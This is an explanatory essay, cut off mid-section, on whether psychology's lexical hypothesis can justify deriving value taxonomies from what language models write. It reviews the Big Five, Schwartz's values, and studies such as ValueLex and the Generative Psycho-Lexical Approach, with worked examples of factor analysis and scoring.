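# Whether the Lexical Hypothesis Can Justify Value Taxonomies for Machines

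## The lexical hypothesis and how it turns words into taxonomies

The lexical hypothesis is the claim that a community's language develops words for the differences among people that matter to that community. Psychologists have relied on it for most of a century to derive taxonomies of human traits, and later of human values, from dictionaries. Since 2024, researchers have also relied on it to derive taxonomies of values from text written by language models, but it is far from obvious that a premise about human communities and their vocabularies can justify this.

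The lexical hypothesis has two parts: characteristics that are important to a group eventually become part of its language, and the more important a characteristic is, the more likely it is that a single word expresses it. English has "stingy" and "brave" but no word for a person who reads the last page of a novel first, presumably because people rarely need to describe someone that way. In *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors*, Saucier and Goldberg (2001) break the approach down into eight premises. They say that words for an attribute appear when people find it worth noticing, and that frequent use keeps those words in the language.

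The lexical hypothesis gives psychologists a reason to trust a list of personality attributes. Researchers can write endless questionnaire items about personality, so nobody can say whether a given hundred is a fair sample. But a language has a limited number of single words for describing people. If important attributes do get words, a researcher who has gone through the whole dictionary can argue that nothing important is missing, without having decided beforehand what is important. Psychologists who build a taxonomy from their own theory need a different defence for it.

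Direct tests of the hypothesis are scarcer than its popularity would suggest. *What Types of Terms Do People Use When Describing an Individual's Personality?*, a study published in *Psychological Science*, called the link between a characteristic's importance and its density in language an untested assumption. Participants used 624 adjectives to describe people they knew, and raters judged how important a characteristic each adjective described. Participants had used adjectives for more important characteristics more often. This gives the hypothesis some support, though the study measured how often people use words today rather than how those words entered the language. The influence could also run the other way, if a trait seems important partly because there is a handy word for it.

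### From Galton to the Big Five

In *Measurement of character* (1884), the English polymath Francis Galton sampled pages of a dictionary's index and estimated that it held at least a thousand words expressive of character, each with its own shade of meaning but sharing much of its meaning with some of the others. Franziska Baumgarten listed 1,093 such terms in German in 1933. In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert searched an unabridged Webster's dictionary of about 400,000 words and found 17,953.

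Allport and Odbert sorted their terms into four groups: stable traits (sociable, aggressive), temporary states and activities (afraid, rejoicing), judgements of a person's conduct or reputation (worthy, irritating), and a remainder that included physical qualities and talents. The sorting was less reliable than the exact totals make it look. Independent judges agreed with one another only about 47 per cent of the time, and Allport and Odbert published Odbert's classification.

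In 1943 Raymond Cattell cut the roughly 4,500 trait terms to 35 variables, a reduction of more than 99 per cent. John, Naumann and Soto (2008), in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, attribute this mainly to the cost of computation at the time. Cattell believed that the 35 variables yielded a dozen underlying dimensions, but others who reanalysed the same variables could not find them. In 1961 Tupes and Christal, working for the US Air Force, analysed eight samples and reported "five relatively strong and recurrent factors and nothing more of any consequence". John Digman later found clerical errors in two of Cattell's studies.

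Warren Norman suspected that Cattell's short list missed further dimensions. His team extracted 18,125 terms from a newer edition of Webster's, discarded pure evaluations and physical and medical terms, set aside temporary states and social roles, and kept roughly 2,800 words for stable traits. Lewis Goldberg dropped the rarest of these and those that seemed least like dispositions, then asked people to rate their own personalities on the remaining 1,710. The ratings again yielded five dimensions. In *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, Goldberg writes that Norman's conjecture was appealing but turned out to be wrong.

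These dimensions, known as the Big Five, are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, and a fifth that psychologists call either intellect or openness to experience. Goldberg chose "big" to mean broad, since each dimension covers many narrower traits, and nobody in this tradition claims that people differ in only five ways.

Saucier and Goldberg compared lexical studies in English and 12 other languages, and found that the Big Five appear most clearly in English and German. Italian and Hungarian studies gave a different set of five, with agreeableness split into two large dimensions, and Hebrew and Philippine studies pointed to seven. These differences are harder to reconcile with the view that the Big Five are a fact of human nature than with the lexical hypothesis itself, since communities may well differ in what they find important.

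### The psycholexical method

Psychologists call the procedure behind these results the psycholexical method. Stripped down, it runs as follows.

1. Collect the words in a dictionary that can describe how one person differs from another.
2. Prune the list. Researchers usually drop obscure words, words that only praise or condemn, and words for bodies, passing moods and social roles. They often merge close synonyms too.
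3. Ask many people to rate themselves, or somebody they know well, on each remaining word.
4. Run a factor analysis on the ratings, to find which words go together and to summarise them by a few underlying dimensions.

L. L. Thurstone, a pioneer of factor analysis, ran a compact version of this kind of study in 1934. Each of 1,300 raters thought of a person they knew well and underlined, in a list of 60 common adjectives, every one they might use to describe that person in conversation. Five factors were enough to account for the correlations. It is partly luck that this number matches the later Big Five, because Thurstone's selection of adjectives was, as Goldberg points out, too idiosyncratic to produce the same five factors.

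The fourth step is the one that turns a list into a taxonomy, and a toy example shows how. Suppose 200 people rate how important each of four things is to them as a guide in life: kindness, generosity, ambition and wealth. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of ratings move together across those people. To compute it, a researcher turns every rating into a standard score (its distance above or below the average rating for that word, in units of that word's standard deviation), multiplies each person's two scores, and averages the products. A correlation near 1 means that people who rate one word high also rate the other high. Near 0, the one rating gives no help in guessing the other. The invented results look like this:

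| | Kindness | Generosity | Ambition | Wealth | Loading on factor A | Loading on factor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | 1 | 0.72 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Generosity | 0.72 | 1 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Ambition | 0.09 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Wealth | −0.09 | −0.01 | 0.55 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

Kindness and generosity go together, ambition and wealth go together, and the two pairs have little to do with each other. A factor is a hypothetical dimension that would explain such a pattern: if people differ in some general concern for others, that one difference would push their ratings of kindness and generosity up or down together. A loading is the correlation between a word and a factor. When the factors are uncorrelated with each other, as here, the loadings reproduce the correlation between any two words *i* and *j* by a simple sum:

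*r*(*i*, *j*) = (loading of *i* on A × loading of *j* on A) + (loading of *i* on B × loading of *j* on B)

For ambition and wealth, that gives 0.1 × (−0.1) + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.55, which matches the table. The sum of a word's squared loadings is the share of its variation that the factors explain. This share is 81 per cent for kindness but only half for wealth, and the rest of the variation in wealth is either specific to that word or noise.

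Factor analysis replaces correlations with fewer numbers only when there are enough variables. With four words, eight loadings replace six correlations. But in one analysis Goldberg grouped the 1,710 adjectives into 75 clusters of related meaning, and five factors reduced the 2,775 correlations among those clusters to 375 loadings.

The result depends on a good deal of judgement. The computer returns only loadings, so a person has to look at the words that load highly and decide that factor A is "concern for others" and factor B "getting ahead". Researchers also have to choose a rotation, because rotating the two factors together reproduces the correlations exactly as well. They normally pick the one in which each word loads strongly on one factor and weakly on the rest. They also choose how many factors to keep. In the studies that Saucier and Goldberg reviewed, keeping one factor gives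 plain evaluation, good qualities against bad ones. Keeping two gives something like dynamism and social propriety, and keeping three gives roughly broad versions of extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

The factors also depend on which words are on the list. If "wealth" is removed from the toy example, ambition has nothing to correlate with, so factor B disappears. Something similar happened with the fifth of the Big Five. In some influential studies, Cattell replaced the variables for intellect with an intelligence test, then left out the test as well. Later analysts, working with the remaining variables, named the fifth factor "culture". Goldberg reports that when researchers put the missing words back, "intellect" proved the better name.

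Every number in the table comes from differences among the raters, which matters a great deal when the subjects are not people. If all 200 raters had given kindness the highest mark, its ratings would not vary, its correlations would be undefined, and the word would drop out of the taxonomy even though everyone valued kindness.

Critics have long criticised the method as a way of studying people. Laypeople use trait words loosely, so two raters may mean different things by "sensitive". Some characteristics are too complicated for one word and may need a page. Most studies have stuck to adjectives, although nouns and verbs describe people too. Vocabulary also leans towards social evaluation. Trofimova (2014), in *Observer Bias*, argues that languages have more words for social than for physical behaviour, and more for negative than for positive emotion, so a factor may come out large because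 the language has many words for that area. Trofimova mainly disputes the belief that the factors reveal biological systems. Saucier and Goldberg never claimed this, since they hold that trait words describe a person's observable characteristics without explaining them, but the objection about uneven vocabulary still holds.

### Values, and a taxonomy that began from theory

The words discussed so far mostly name traits, whereas a value is a broad goal or standard that guides choices across situations, such as fairness or security. In *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi distinguish traits, which are descriptive, from values, which are motivational. People are called creative because they do creative things, but someone can value creativity, thinking it important and wanting to be creative, without doing anything creative. When they pooled 60 studies, they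 found consistent but generally not strong relationships between traits and values.

*A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence against the view, still held by some psychologists, that values are surface expressions of traits. Among 2,875 Australian adults studied over two years, the more important a value was to people, the more stable it tended to remain, while the stability of a trait hardly depended on how strongly a person had it. The distinction also matters for the rating step, because an acquaintance can see whether someone is kind but usually has to ask what that person considers important.

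Researchers have run psycholexical studies of value words in several languages. The most widely used taxonomy of values did not come out of a dictionary, though. Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, starts from three requirements of human existence: the needs of individuals as biological organisms, the demands of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity follows from the second and third, because interaction goes smoothly and groups hold together only if people restrain impulses that might hurt others. Self-direction follows from the organism's need for mastery together with the need for autonomy in dealing with others. Reasoning of this kind leads Schwartz to ten values, here in their order around a circle:

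| Value | What it aims at | Region of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
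| Security | Safety, harmony and stability | Conservation |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards of competence | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Shared by self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |

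Universalism follows self-direction and completes the circle. The consequences of acting on each value determine its position. Pursuing personal success tends to get in the way of helping others but fits well with seeking status, so achievement lies opposite benevolence and next to power. If voting for the left correlates most positively with universalism and most negatively with security, the theory predicts that its correlations with the other values fall step by step along both arcs from universalism to security.

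Schwartz reports evidence for the structure in samples from 67 nations. In 18 countries, local researchers also added survey items for values they thought the list might have missed, and no eleventh value emerged. Schwartz acknowledges that no test can settle whether the list is complete. This test was also lenient in one respect, because the researchers assigned each added item to one of the ten existing values before checking whether it correlated as expected.

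The circle and the Big Five therefore differ in structure. Trait researchers usually look for factors that are as independent as possible, while Schwartz places values by how they conflict and agree. The two also use words at different stages, which the label "lexical" can hide. Chen and Ye (2025), in *From Affect to Values*, cite the assumption that more significant characteristics are more likely to find expression in language, and they call their approach lexical. But they began with 1,068 English words already sorted under Schwartz's ten headings, translated them into Chinese, and kept the 1,033 translations that raters thought fitted their headings best, before adding further Chinese terms. Researchers can use such a dictionary to measure how often security words appear in someone's writing, but not to discover a value that Schwartz left out, which is the purpose of a psycholexical study.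 Schwartz and the Dutch psychologist Boele De Raad have argued over which starting point is better for studying values.

In recent work on machines, language models take the place of the people. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Developers first adjust the settings until the network is good at predicting a very large body of mostly human writing. This produces a base model, which continues a text in the style in which it began, whether it is a recipe or a sermon. In post-training, developers train the network further on examples of good answers, and on feedback that favours some answers over others, until it follows instructions and acts as an assistant. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is using a post-trained model, for which a company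 has made deliberate choices about what the answers should be like.

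## The case that models' own words reveal their values

Schwartz did not need the lexical hypothesis, because a theorist of human values can reason from what human bodies and societies require. Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Norms*, grant this but argue that language models are different. A model has no biological needs for a theorist to reason from, and on their account it gets its beliefs, traits and preferences only from its training data, where people have already named values such as fairness, justice and efficiency. If a model learned its values from that writing, those words are a sensible place to look for them.

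Some later evidence supports the first step of this argument. Developers often steer post-training with a reward model, a network that scores candidate answers, and they usually build it from a base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) measured the leanings of both kinds of model with psychologists' word lists for agency (freedom, success, ability), communion (love, support, friendship), and moral concerns. It found that the base models' leanings carry over to the reward models. This makes it more plausible that values come from text, though it doesn't show whether the important ones end up as single words.

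The other half of the argument is about how values are measured. Most researchers who measure values in models use Schwartz's ten values, often through questionnaires written for people, according to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025). A questionnaire can only measure the values it already contains. Biedma and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that, when asked whether sanctity is important to it, answers no and lists accuracy, objectivity and respect instead. Accuracy and objectivity are not separate values among Schwartz's ten.

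The best evidence that human lists leave out some of the values models express comes from real conversations. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied 308,210 conversations from one week in February 2025 between users and Claude, the assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. They had a Claude model label the values expressed on the assistant's side of each conversation, which produced 3,307 different labels. Practical values (such as efficiency) and epistemic values (such as logical coherence) accounted for more than half of all the times the assistant expressed a value, and few of the human frameworks they examined included epistemic values. But they also found an equivalent for each of Schwartz's values, which suggests that the human lists are incomplete for models rather than wrong.

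Huang and colleagues grouped their labels by similarity of meaning, which gave five broad families (practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal). They didn't use the lexical hypothesis, and they didn't claim that the values in a family rise and fall together across models. Researchers make that claim in a psycholexical study, so they need many respondents as well as many words.

If a taxonomy is built specially for models, it also can't be used to compare them with people on the same scale. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) makes such a comparison by placing models and World Values Survey respondents in the space of Schwartz's ten values, which requires a list that fits both. A shared list isn't needed to study only how models differ from one another.

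### ValueLex, which asks models directly

Biedma and colleagues, who call their procedure ValueLex, explicitly assume that the significant values of language models are "encapsulated into single words in their internal parameter space". Parameters are a network's adjustable numerical settings and don't literally contain words, so the phrase needs some interpretation. Elsewhere the researchers write of values that permeate a group of models' "internal language space", and in a diagram they state the assumption in its ordinary form, about humans. The most workable reading is that if a value matters to how a model answers, the model will readily produce a word for it. This is also the only reading the study can test, since the procedure doesn't examine a network's internals.

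A psycholexical study needs hundreds of individuals, but in early 2024 there were not hundreds of suitable language models. Biedma and colleagues list 32, including GPT-4, Gemini, and several versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Baichuan. They turned these into 525 respondents by varying sampling settings such as temperature and top-p, which affect how a program picks each piece of text from the model's probabilities. At low temperatures, the program nearly always picks the most likely piece, while higher temperatures make it pick less likely ones more often. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely pieces whose probabilities together reach a threshold. GPT-3.5 Turbo with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95 counted as one respondent, and the smallest Mistral model at 0.5 and 0.7 counted as another.

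Each respondent then answered 15 direct questions several times. A typical one was "List the words that most accurately represent your value system", and a more cautious version added "if you were to have one". In response to a request of this kind, one Baichuan model listed respect, accuracy, fairness, kindness and efficiency. The wording of the questions may have shaped the result. Eight of the 15 refer to the model as a language model, for instance by asking which virtues it would hold in the highest regard "as an LLM", and this encourages answers that use the vocabulary of a product description.

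Biedma and colleagues used matching rules and GPT-4's judgement to pick the value words out of the answers. They collected 43,884 words, which reduced to 197 distinct terms. These terms form the lexicon, which serves the same purpose as the pruned dictionary in a human study.

The next step was a factor analysis of which words tend to appear together in the answers. In studies of people, the data are instead the ratings that respondents give to every word on the list. Here, if answers containing "empathy" also tend to contain "kindness", the two words count as correlated. To decide how many dimensions to keep, the researchers used the eigenvalues, which measure how much of the total variation each successive factor accounts for.

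They then refined the groups by meaning, using word embeddings and the k-means algorithm. A word embedding represents a word as a long list of numbers. Words with similar uses get similar lists, so researchers can treat words as points in space. The k-means algorithm sorts these points into a chosen number of clusters. It starts with provisional centres, assigns each word to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its words, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Finally, GPT-4, which was also one of the respondents, proposed a name for each cluster based on its words. Researchers do this themselves in human studies, but Biedma and colleagues used a model to keep their own biases out.

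The result has three dimensions, each with two subdimensions:

| Dimension | Subdimension | Sample words |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Self-Competent | accuracy, improvement, completeness, knowledge |
| Competence | User-Oriented | helpful, factual, cooperativeness, informative |
| Character | Social | friendliness, empathetic |
| Character | Idealistic | altruism, patriotism, environmentalism, freedom |
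| Integrity | Professional | confidentiality, explainability, accessibility |
| Integrity | Ethical | unbiased, justice |

Biedma and colleagues see elements of Schwartz's achievement and power in Competence, and of his benevolence and universalism in Character. They think Integrity is more specific to language models. They also report that these dimensions don't inherently conflict, unlike the values on Schwartz's circle, and suggest that this is because models lack personal motivations and a social life. The same method applied to base models produced four dimensions that look much more like Schwartz's.

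A more mundane explanation is that listing values doesn't force a choice between them. Schwartz's values conflict when people act on them, but a respondent can list both accuracy and empathy without deciding between an accurate reply and a kind one. A study of lists would therefore probably find little conflict even if there were plenty of it in the model's behaviour.

Biedma and colleagues then used a less direct method to score each model on the taxonomy's dimensions. They adapted the psychologist Julian Rotter's sentence completion test, in which a person finishes sentences and a psychologist reads the endings for signs of the person's concerns. Their version has 50 openings, such as "My greatest worry is", which a model might complete by naming unrepresentative training data. GPT-4 marked each completion from 0 (conflicts with the dimension) to 6 (in line with it). Its marks agreed well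 with those of human markers, with a weighted kappa of 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A model's score on a dimension is the average over all openings, sampling settings and repeats. All the models scored high on Competence, and larger models scored higher on it and slightly lower on the other dimensions.

ValueLex also measures values indirectly, through sentence completions, but only after the taxonomy is set. If the direct questions missed a value, the completions would not be scored for it.

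### The Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach, which reads values out of advice

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pursued the same goal with a method more familiar to psychologists in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*. The group, based at Peking University, released the paper in February and published it that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Vienna.

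Their premise, that language captures all salient values, resembles that of ValueLex but drops the single-word part of the lexical hypothesis. Their final list includes phrases such as "work-life balance", "law-abiding behavior" and "freedom of speech", which a dictionary search would miss. Allowing phrases improves coverage, but it gives up the claim to completeness that a finite dictionary allows, because a corpus of model output can always grow.

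Ye and colleagues instead offer a check on coverage. They looked for the values on their list in 512 conversations between people and models, of four kinds likely to involve values. The conversations matched 47.6 of the values on average, and none matched fewer than six. Schwartz's ten values turned up in 93 per cent of the conversations. This shows that Ye and colleagues' list is rich, but a list can match every conversation many times and still omit some values. Schwartz's list also did fairly well, given that it has only ten items and a psychologist drew it up for people.

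The procedure has five steps. The first three produce a lexicon from existing text, and the last two score new answers and find the structure. In an invented example, a user has been offered a promotion in another city, but accepting would leave a sister to look after their ill father alone. The user asks what to do, and a model replies: "Talk to your sister before you accept, since most of the work will fall on her and she should have a say. Then give the job a serious look, because a fresh start somewhere new can be good for you. Whatever you decide, keep enough savings to move back if it goes wrong." The real study took the lexicon and the scores from different texts, but this example uses one answer for both.

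**Extracting statements.** A language model breaks the answer into short value-laden statements, which the authors call perceptions. The idea comes from an old finding in psychology that people notice what fits their interests and needs: told of plans for a new park, one person thinks of the fun and another of the bill. A perception should reflect a value of whoever wrote the text, contain only one point, and make sense on its own, and together the perceptions should leave nothing out. Our answer might give three of them:

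- giving a sister a say in a decision that shifts work onto her
- openness to a fresh start in a new city
- keeping savings so that a move can be undone

A second model, called Kaleido, names the values behind each statement. It might produce "fairness" and "equity" from the first, "adventure" from the second, and "prudence" and "safety" from the third. In an earlier evaluation, all three annotators approved 91 per cent of the values Kaleido generated.

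To filter the terms, the software compares them by shared wording and by embedding, and when two overlap heavily, it keeps the more frequent one. If "equity" is more common than "fairness" in the whole collection, the software removes "fairness". The stated reason is that frequency reflects priority, which is similar to the old claim that words for important attributes get used more.

The real collection drew on four sources, and the numbers show something odd:

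| Source | Mentions of values | Distinct terms |
|---|---|---|
| ValueBench (answers to requests for advice) | 37,526 | 330 |
| Earlier work by the same group | 62,762 | 361 |
| ValueLex (answers to direct questions) | 5,151 | 745 |
| BeaverTails (a collection of text for safety research) | 21,968 | 395 |
| All four together | 127,407 | 1,183 |
| After filtering | | 123 |

ValueLex's direct questions supplied only 4 per cent of the mentions but more distinct terms than any other source. Much of the variety in Ye and colleagues' initial list therefore came from direct questions, a method they think poorly of. The filter probably removed a good part of that variety, because it favours frequent terms and most ValueLex terms must have been rare.

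Finding out which values go together required a score for every respondent on each of the 123 values. A model wrote one question per value, always a user's request for advice about a dilemma, and each of 693 respondents received all 123 questions. The respondents were 33 post-trained models, each under 21 different prompts, most of which told the model to answer as an assistant with a particular desire. At one answer per question, that makes more than 85,000 answers.

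The scoring uses a method called Generative Psychometrics for Values, which Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, had introduced in an earlier paper. After the text has been cut into perceptions, an evaluator model named ValueLlama reads each perception next to each value and answers two questions. Is the perception relevant to the value at all? If so, does it support the value, oppose it, or could it be either? ValueLlama gives probabilities for its answers. When the probability of relevance is above 0.5 and the likeliest verdict is "support" or "oppose", the score is

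score = *p*(support) − *p*(oppose)

which runs from −1 to 1. Otherwise that perception doesn't count for that value. With invented probabilities, part of the scoring of our answer looks like this:

| Statement | Value | Relevant | Supports | Opposes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A say for the sister | Equity | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| A say for the sister | Prudence | 0.30 | | | not counted |
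| A fresh start | Adventure | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Savings to move back | Adventure | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.66 | −0.56 |
| Savings to move back | Prudence | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.92 |

A respondent's score on a value is the average over all the perceptions that count. For this answer alone, the scores are 0.88 for equity, 0.92 for prudence, and (0.76 − 0.56) ÷ 2 = 0.10 for adventure. Two lukewarm statements could also average 0.10, so a score near zero may mean either indifference or opposing statements that cancel out.

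The earlier paper reports results for ValueLlama, a small Llama 3 model further trained on questionnaire items and on value judgements generated by other models. On 200 questionnaire items about values that its developers had kept out of training, it judged relevance correctly 90 per cent of the time and support or opposition 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 79.8 and 87.5 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. The longer version, *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024), adds a check on the extraction step, in which four trained annotators accepted about 90 per cent of perceptions as value-laden and accurate. But there were only 88 perceptions, all from blogs written by people, and chatbot advice is a different sort of text. A blogger who enjoys seeing old classmates is describing a feeling, but it is less clear that a recommendation to keep some savings reveals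 anything about the model that gives it.

A table in the same longer version shows why the later study needed so many prompts. With an ordinary "helpful assistant" prompt, all 17 post-trained models came out in favour of security, benevolence, universalism, self-direction, stimulation and achievement, and against conformity. They therefore differed only in degree on these seven of Schwartz's ten values. Factor analysis relies on differences among respondents, and models with only that prompt may not differ very much.

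The last step is a principal component analysis of a table with 693 rows and 123 columns. Factor analysis is similar but models only the variation that values share, whereas principal components summarise all of it, including noise. The first component is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most across respondents. Its 123 weights, **a**, are chosen to make **a**ᵀ**Ra** as large as possible while their squares add up to 1, where **R** is the table of correlations between every pair of values. That maximum is the first eigenvalue, *λ*, and the loading of value *i* is *a*ᵢ√*λ*. Since the 123 standardised scores have a total variance of 123, the component accounts for *λ* ÷ 123 of it. Each later component is found in the same way from the variation that remains.

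When Ye and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues in order, the curve flattened at the fifth or sixth component. They kept five components because that number gave reliable scales, and they removed some values that blurred the pattern.

| Factor | Sample values and loadings | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | equity 0.890, empathy 0.885, teamwork 0.872, democracy 0.813 | 0.957 |
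| Risk-Taking | challenge 0.812, boldness 0.804, adventure 0.798, stability −0.701 | 0.919 |
| Rule-Following | realism 0.708, order 0.694, responsibility 0.682, prudence 0.676 | 0.842 |
| Self-Competence | confidence 0.601, impact 0.527, achievement 0.455 | 0.761 |
| Rationality | objectivity 0.705, evidence-based 0.649, logic 0.618, neutrality 0.522 | 0.722 |

The high ratings for equity and prudence in the invented answer would raise the respondent's scores on Social Responsibility and Rule-Following but barely change its score on Risk-Taking.

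Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently the items in a scale go together. Psychologists usually want at least 0.7, and all five factors reach it, though this is partly because the authors had reliability in mind when they chose what to keep. Alpha also grows with the length of the scale. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, the standardised version is

*α* = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

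Social Responsibility has 43 values and an alpha of 0.957, which implies an average correlation of about 0.34 between its values. Rationality has four values and an alpha of 0.722, which implies an average correlation of about 0.39. So the values in the largest factor are no more strongly correlated than those in the smallest, and its alpha is higher only because it has more values.

The full list for Social Responsibility includes equity, empathy, accuracy, professionalism, hope, knowledge and multilateralism. These have no obvious common feature, except that one would expect a good answer to show them. Much of this factor may therefore be the general evaluation, good versus bad, that researchers find in human traits when they keep only one factor.

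Social Responsibility, Rule-Following and Rationality correlate positively with one another and negatively with Risk-Taking, and the factors can be arranged around a circle, as Schwartz's values can. This structure differs in an important way from that of ValueLex, where Biedma and colleagues found no inherent conflict among models' values. The difference in method could easily explain the different results, because advice on a dilemma has to favor one option and many of the 693 respondents were instructed to want conflicting things.

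Ye and colleagues also scored their respondents on Schwartz's ten values, to see how much the new factors add. Self-Competence correlates at 0.66 with achievement, Social Responsibility at 0.65 with benevolence, and Risk-Taking at −0.78 with security. Rationality is the exception, since its highest correlation with any Schwartz value is 0.47, with universalism. Huang and colleagues' study of real conversations, which used a very different method, also suggests that Schwartz's list has a gap around evidence, logic and objectivity. This agreement is probably the strongest single result in favour of building a taxonomy from what models write.

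### Why not simply ask?

Ye and colleagues give several reasons for inferring values from advice instead of asking about them. Two come from research on people, who tend to report the values that others approve of and may not recognise a value of their own until a situation brings it into play. These reasons need care when applied to a model. The first doesn't require a chatbot to feel embarrassed, because post-training rewards answers that people like, such as lists of agreeable virtues.

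They also looked for gaps in the ValueLex lexicon and found no word that met their cut-off for similarity in meaning to three of Schwartz's values: achievement, self-direction and hedonism. All three appeared in responses to their own indirect questions. The evidence for hedonism includes a statement about considering "lifestyle enjoyment in the new city". That sounds like advice to someone thinking of moving, and a sensible adviser would mention enjoyment whether or not they valued pleasure themselves. Some of the additional values that indirect questions bring up may therefore belong to the user's problem rather than to the model.

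Ye and colleagues matched each ValueLex word to the nearest Schwartz value and worked out which values tend to occur in the same lists. Apart from the two self-enhancement values, power and achievement, the pattern generally contradicted Schwartz's circle, and they took this as a sign that appearing together in a list is a poor measure of how values relate. They may well be right, but this reasoning is awkward for a project that starts from the idea that models might not share the human structure, because it treats a departure from that structure as a fault in the measure.

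The earlier paper's comparison of methods is more persuasive on one point. Ye and colleagues measured the 17 models with ordinary questionnaires, with ValueBench, which rewrites questionnaire items as requests for advice and rates how far the answer leans towards yes, and with their own scoring of free text. With the first two methods, nearly all of Schwartz's values correlated positively, so a model that scored high on power tended to score high on benevolence too. The most likely explanation is that some models agree more than others, whatever the item. Ye and colleagues also tested four pairs of values, such as indulgence and hedonism, that come from different theories but ought to correlate. The average correlation was 0.21 for questionnaires, −0.01 for ValueBench and 0.57 for free text.

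ValueBench did worst even though it also asks for advice, so indirect wording can't explain the difference. The gain must come from letting the model write freely or from how ValueLlama scores the result. The authors think ValueLlama's training, which taught it how values relate, may have helped. Studies covered in the review of the field also usually find that questionnaire answers often diverge from open-ended ones. The case against simply asking models about their values is therefore strong, but the case that scored advice reveals those values is weaker because it relies on the evaluator.

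### What has happened on newer models

Both taxonomies describe older models. ValueLex used models from 2023 and early 2024, and a few older ones. The newest models in the later study, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, date from 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated either study on models from 2025 or 2026.

The closest study, *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), examines traits in agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The researchers collected 345,667 published records of such work and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models, some as recent as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Because they used existing records, they did not have to question the models.

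Proponents cite the lexical hypothesis as the basis of the Big Five, but they rely on a later finding, that a person's choice of words reflects their traits. The lexical hypothesis is about which words a community has, while the later finding is about how often an individual uses them. The later claim is easier to defend for machines because it requires only that models use our vocabulary differently from one another, not that they have their own.

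Zhao and colleagues computed 318 features from each record. Of these, 107 were linguistic, mostly the percentage of words in some category such as pronouns or positive emotion, and 211 described actions, such as how often planning follows analysis. They statistically removed the effects of the task and of the software around the model. They then kept the 79 features that were stable when they split a model's records in half, were consistent across kinds of task, and differed between models. Factor analysis of these gave two action factors, planful and deliberate, and four language factors, which they named talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist.

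The three tests improve on the studies of values, which added words to the lexicon without requiring that they distinguish one model from another. But the categories come from existing schemes, a dictionary of English word types and a list of agent behaviours, so the study shows how features group but not what features there are.

One finding that matters for value taxonomies is that models' behaviour was almost unrelated to how the same models described themselves on a Big Five questionnaire. The average absolute correlation was 0.11. Among the pairs that should have matched, the largest correlation was 0.20, and it ran in the wrong direction. Comparable correlations in people are around 0.30. Although traits are not values, this counts against any lexicon that comes from asking models to describe themselves.

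Models have also changed a great deal. Newer models tend to score lower on the responsible factor, which mostly measures use of "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" (a correlation of −0.68 with release date), and on the energetic factor (−0.53). They tend to score higher on the planful factor (0.42). Zhao and colleagues attribute most of this to post-training for agent work, which rewards terse execution over conversation. Because the dimensions were held fixed, these correlations can't show whether the dimensions themselves have changed. But ValueLex collected its words for Competence and Character from models used mainly for chat, and a lexicon collected today from models that run for hours at a command line might well look different.

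## The objection that these words were made to tell people apart

A lexicon collected from newer models might look different, but it would still consist of words that people made to describe one another. Biedma et al. and Ye et al. both use such words to sort machines. Whether that is legitimate depends on why the lexical hypothesis is plausible for people.

Someone about to share a boat with a neighbour, or lend them money, has good reason to know how that neighbour differs from the others. Neighbours watch one another, and what they see affects whom they work with. They also describe one another to people who weren't there, which is quicker with a single word. Others who need the word start using it, and their children learn it from them. A word nobody has much use for eventually disappears.

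To survive, a word also has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people would rarely use a word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table, and that a listener would learn nothing from a word that applied to everything.

Language models got their vocabulary from training text, not from a need to tell one another apart. "Stingy" entered English because people had to deal with stingy people. Models would have learned the word whether or not they differ in anything like stinginess, so its presence in their vocabulary is not evidence that they do.

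A defender could answer that what matters is which inherited words a model uses. If a model keeps listing accuracy and never piety, that may well be informative. But this is a claim about individual speakers' habits, while the lexical hypothesis is about the vocabulary a community builds up.

### Eight premises, applied to models

Saucier and Goldberg's eight premises help to locate the problem. In plain words, they are:

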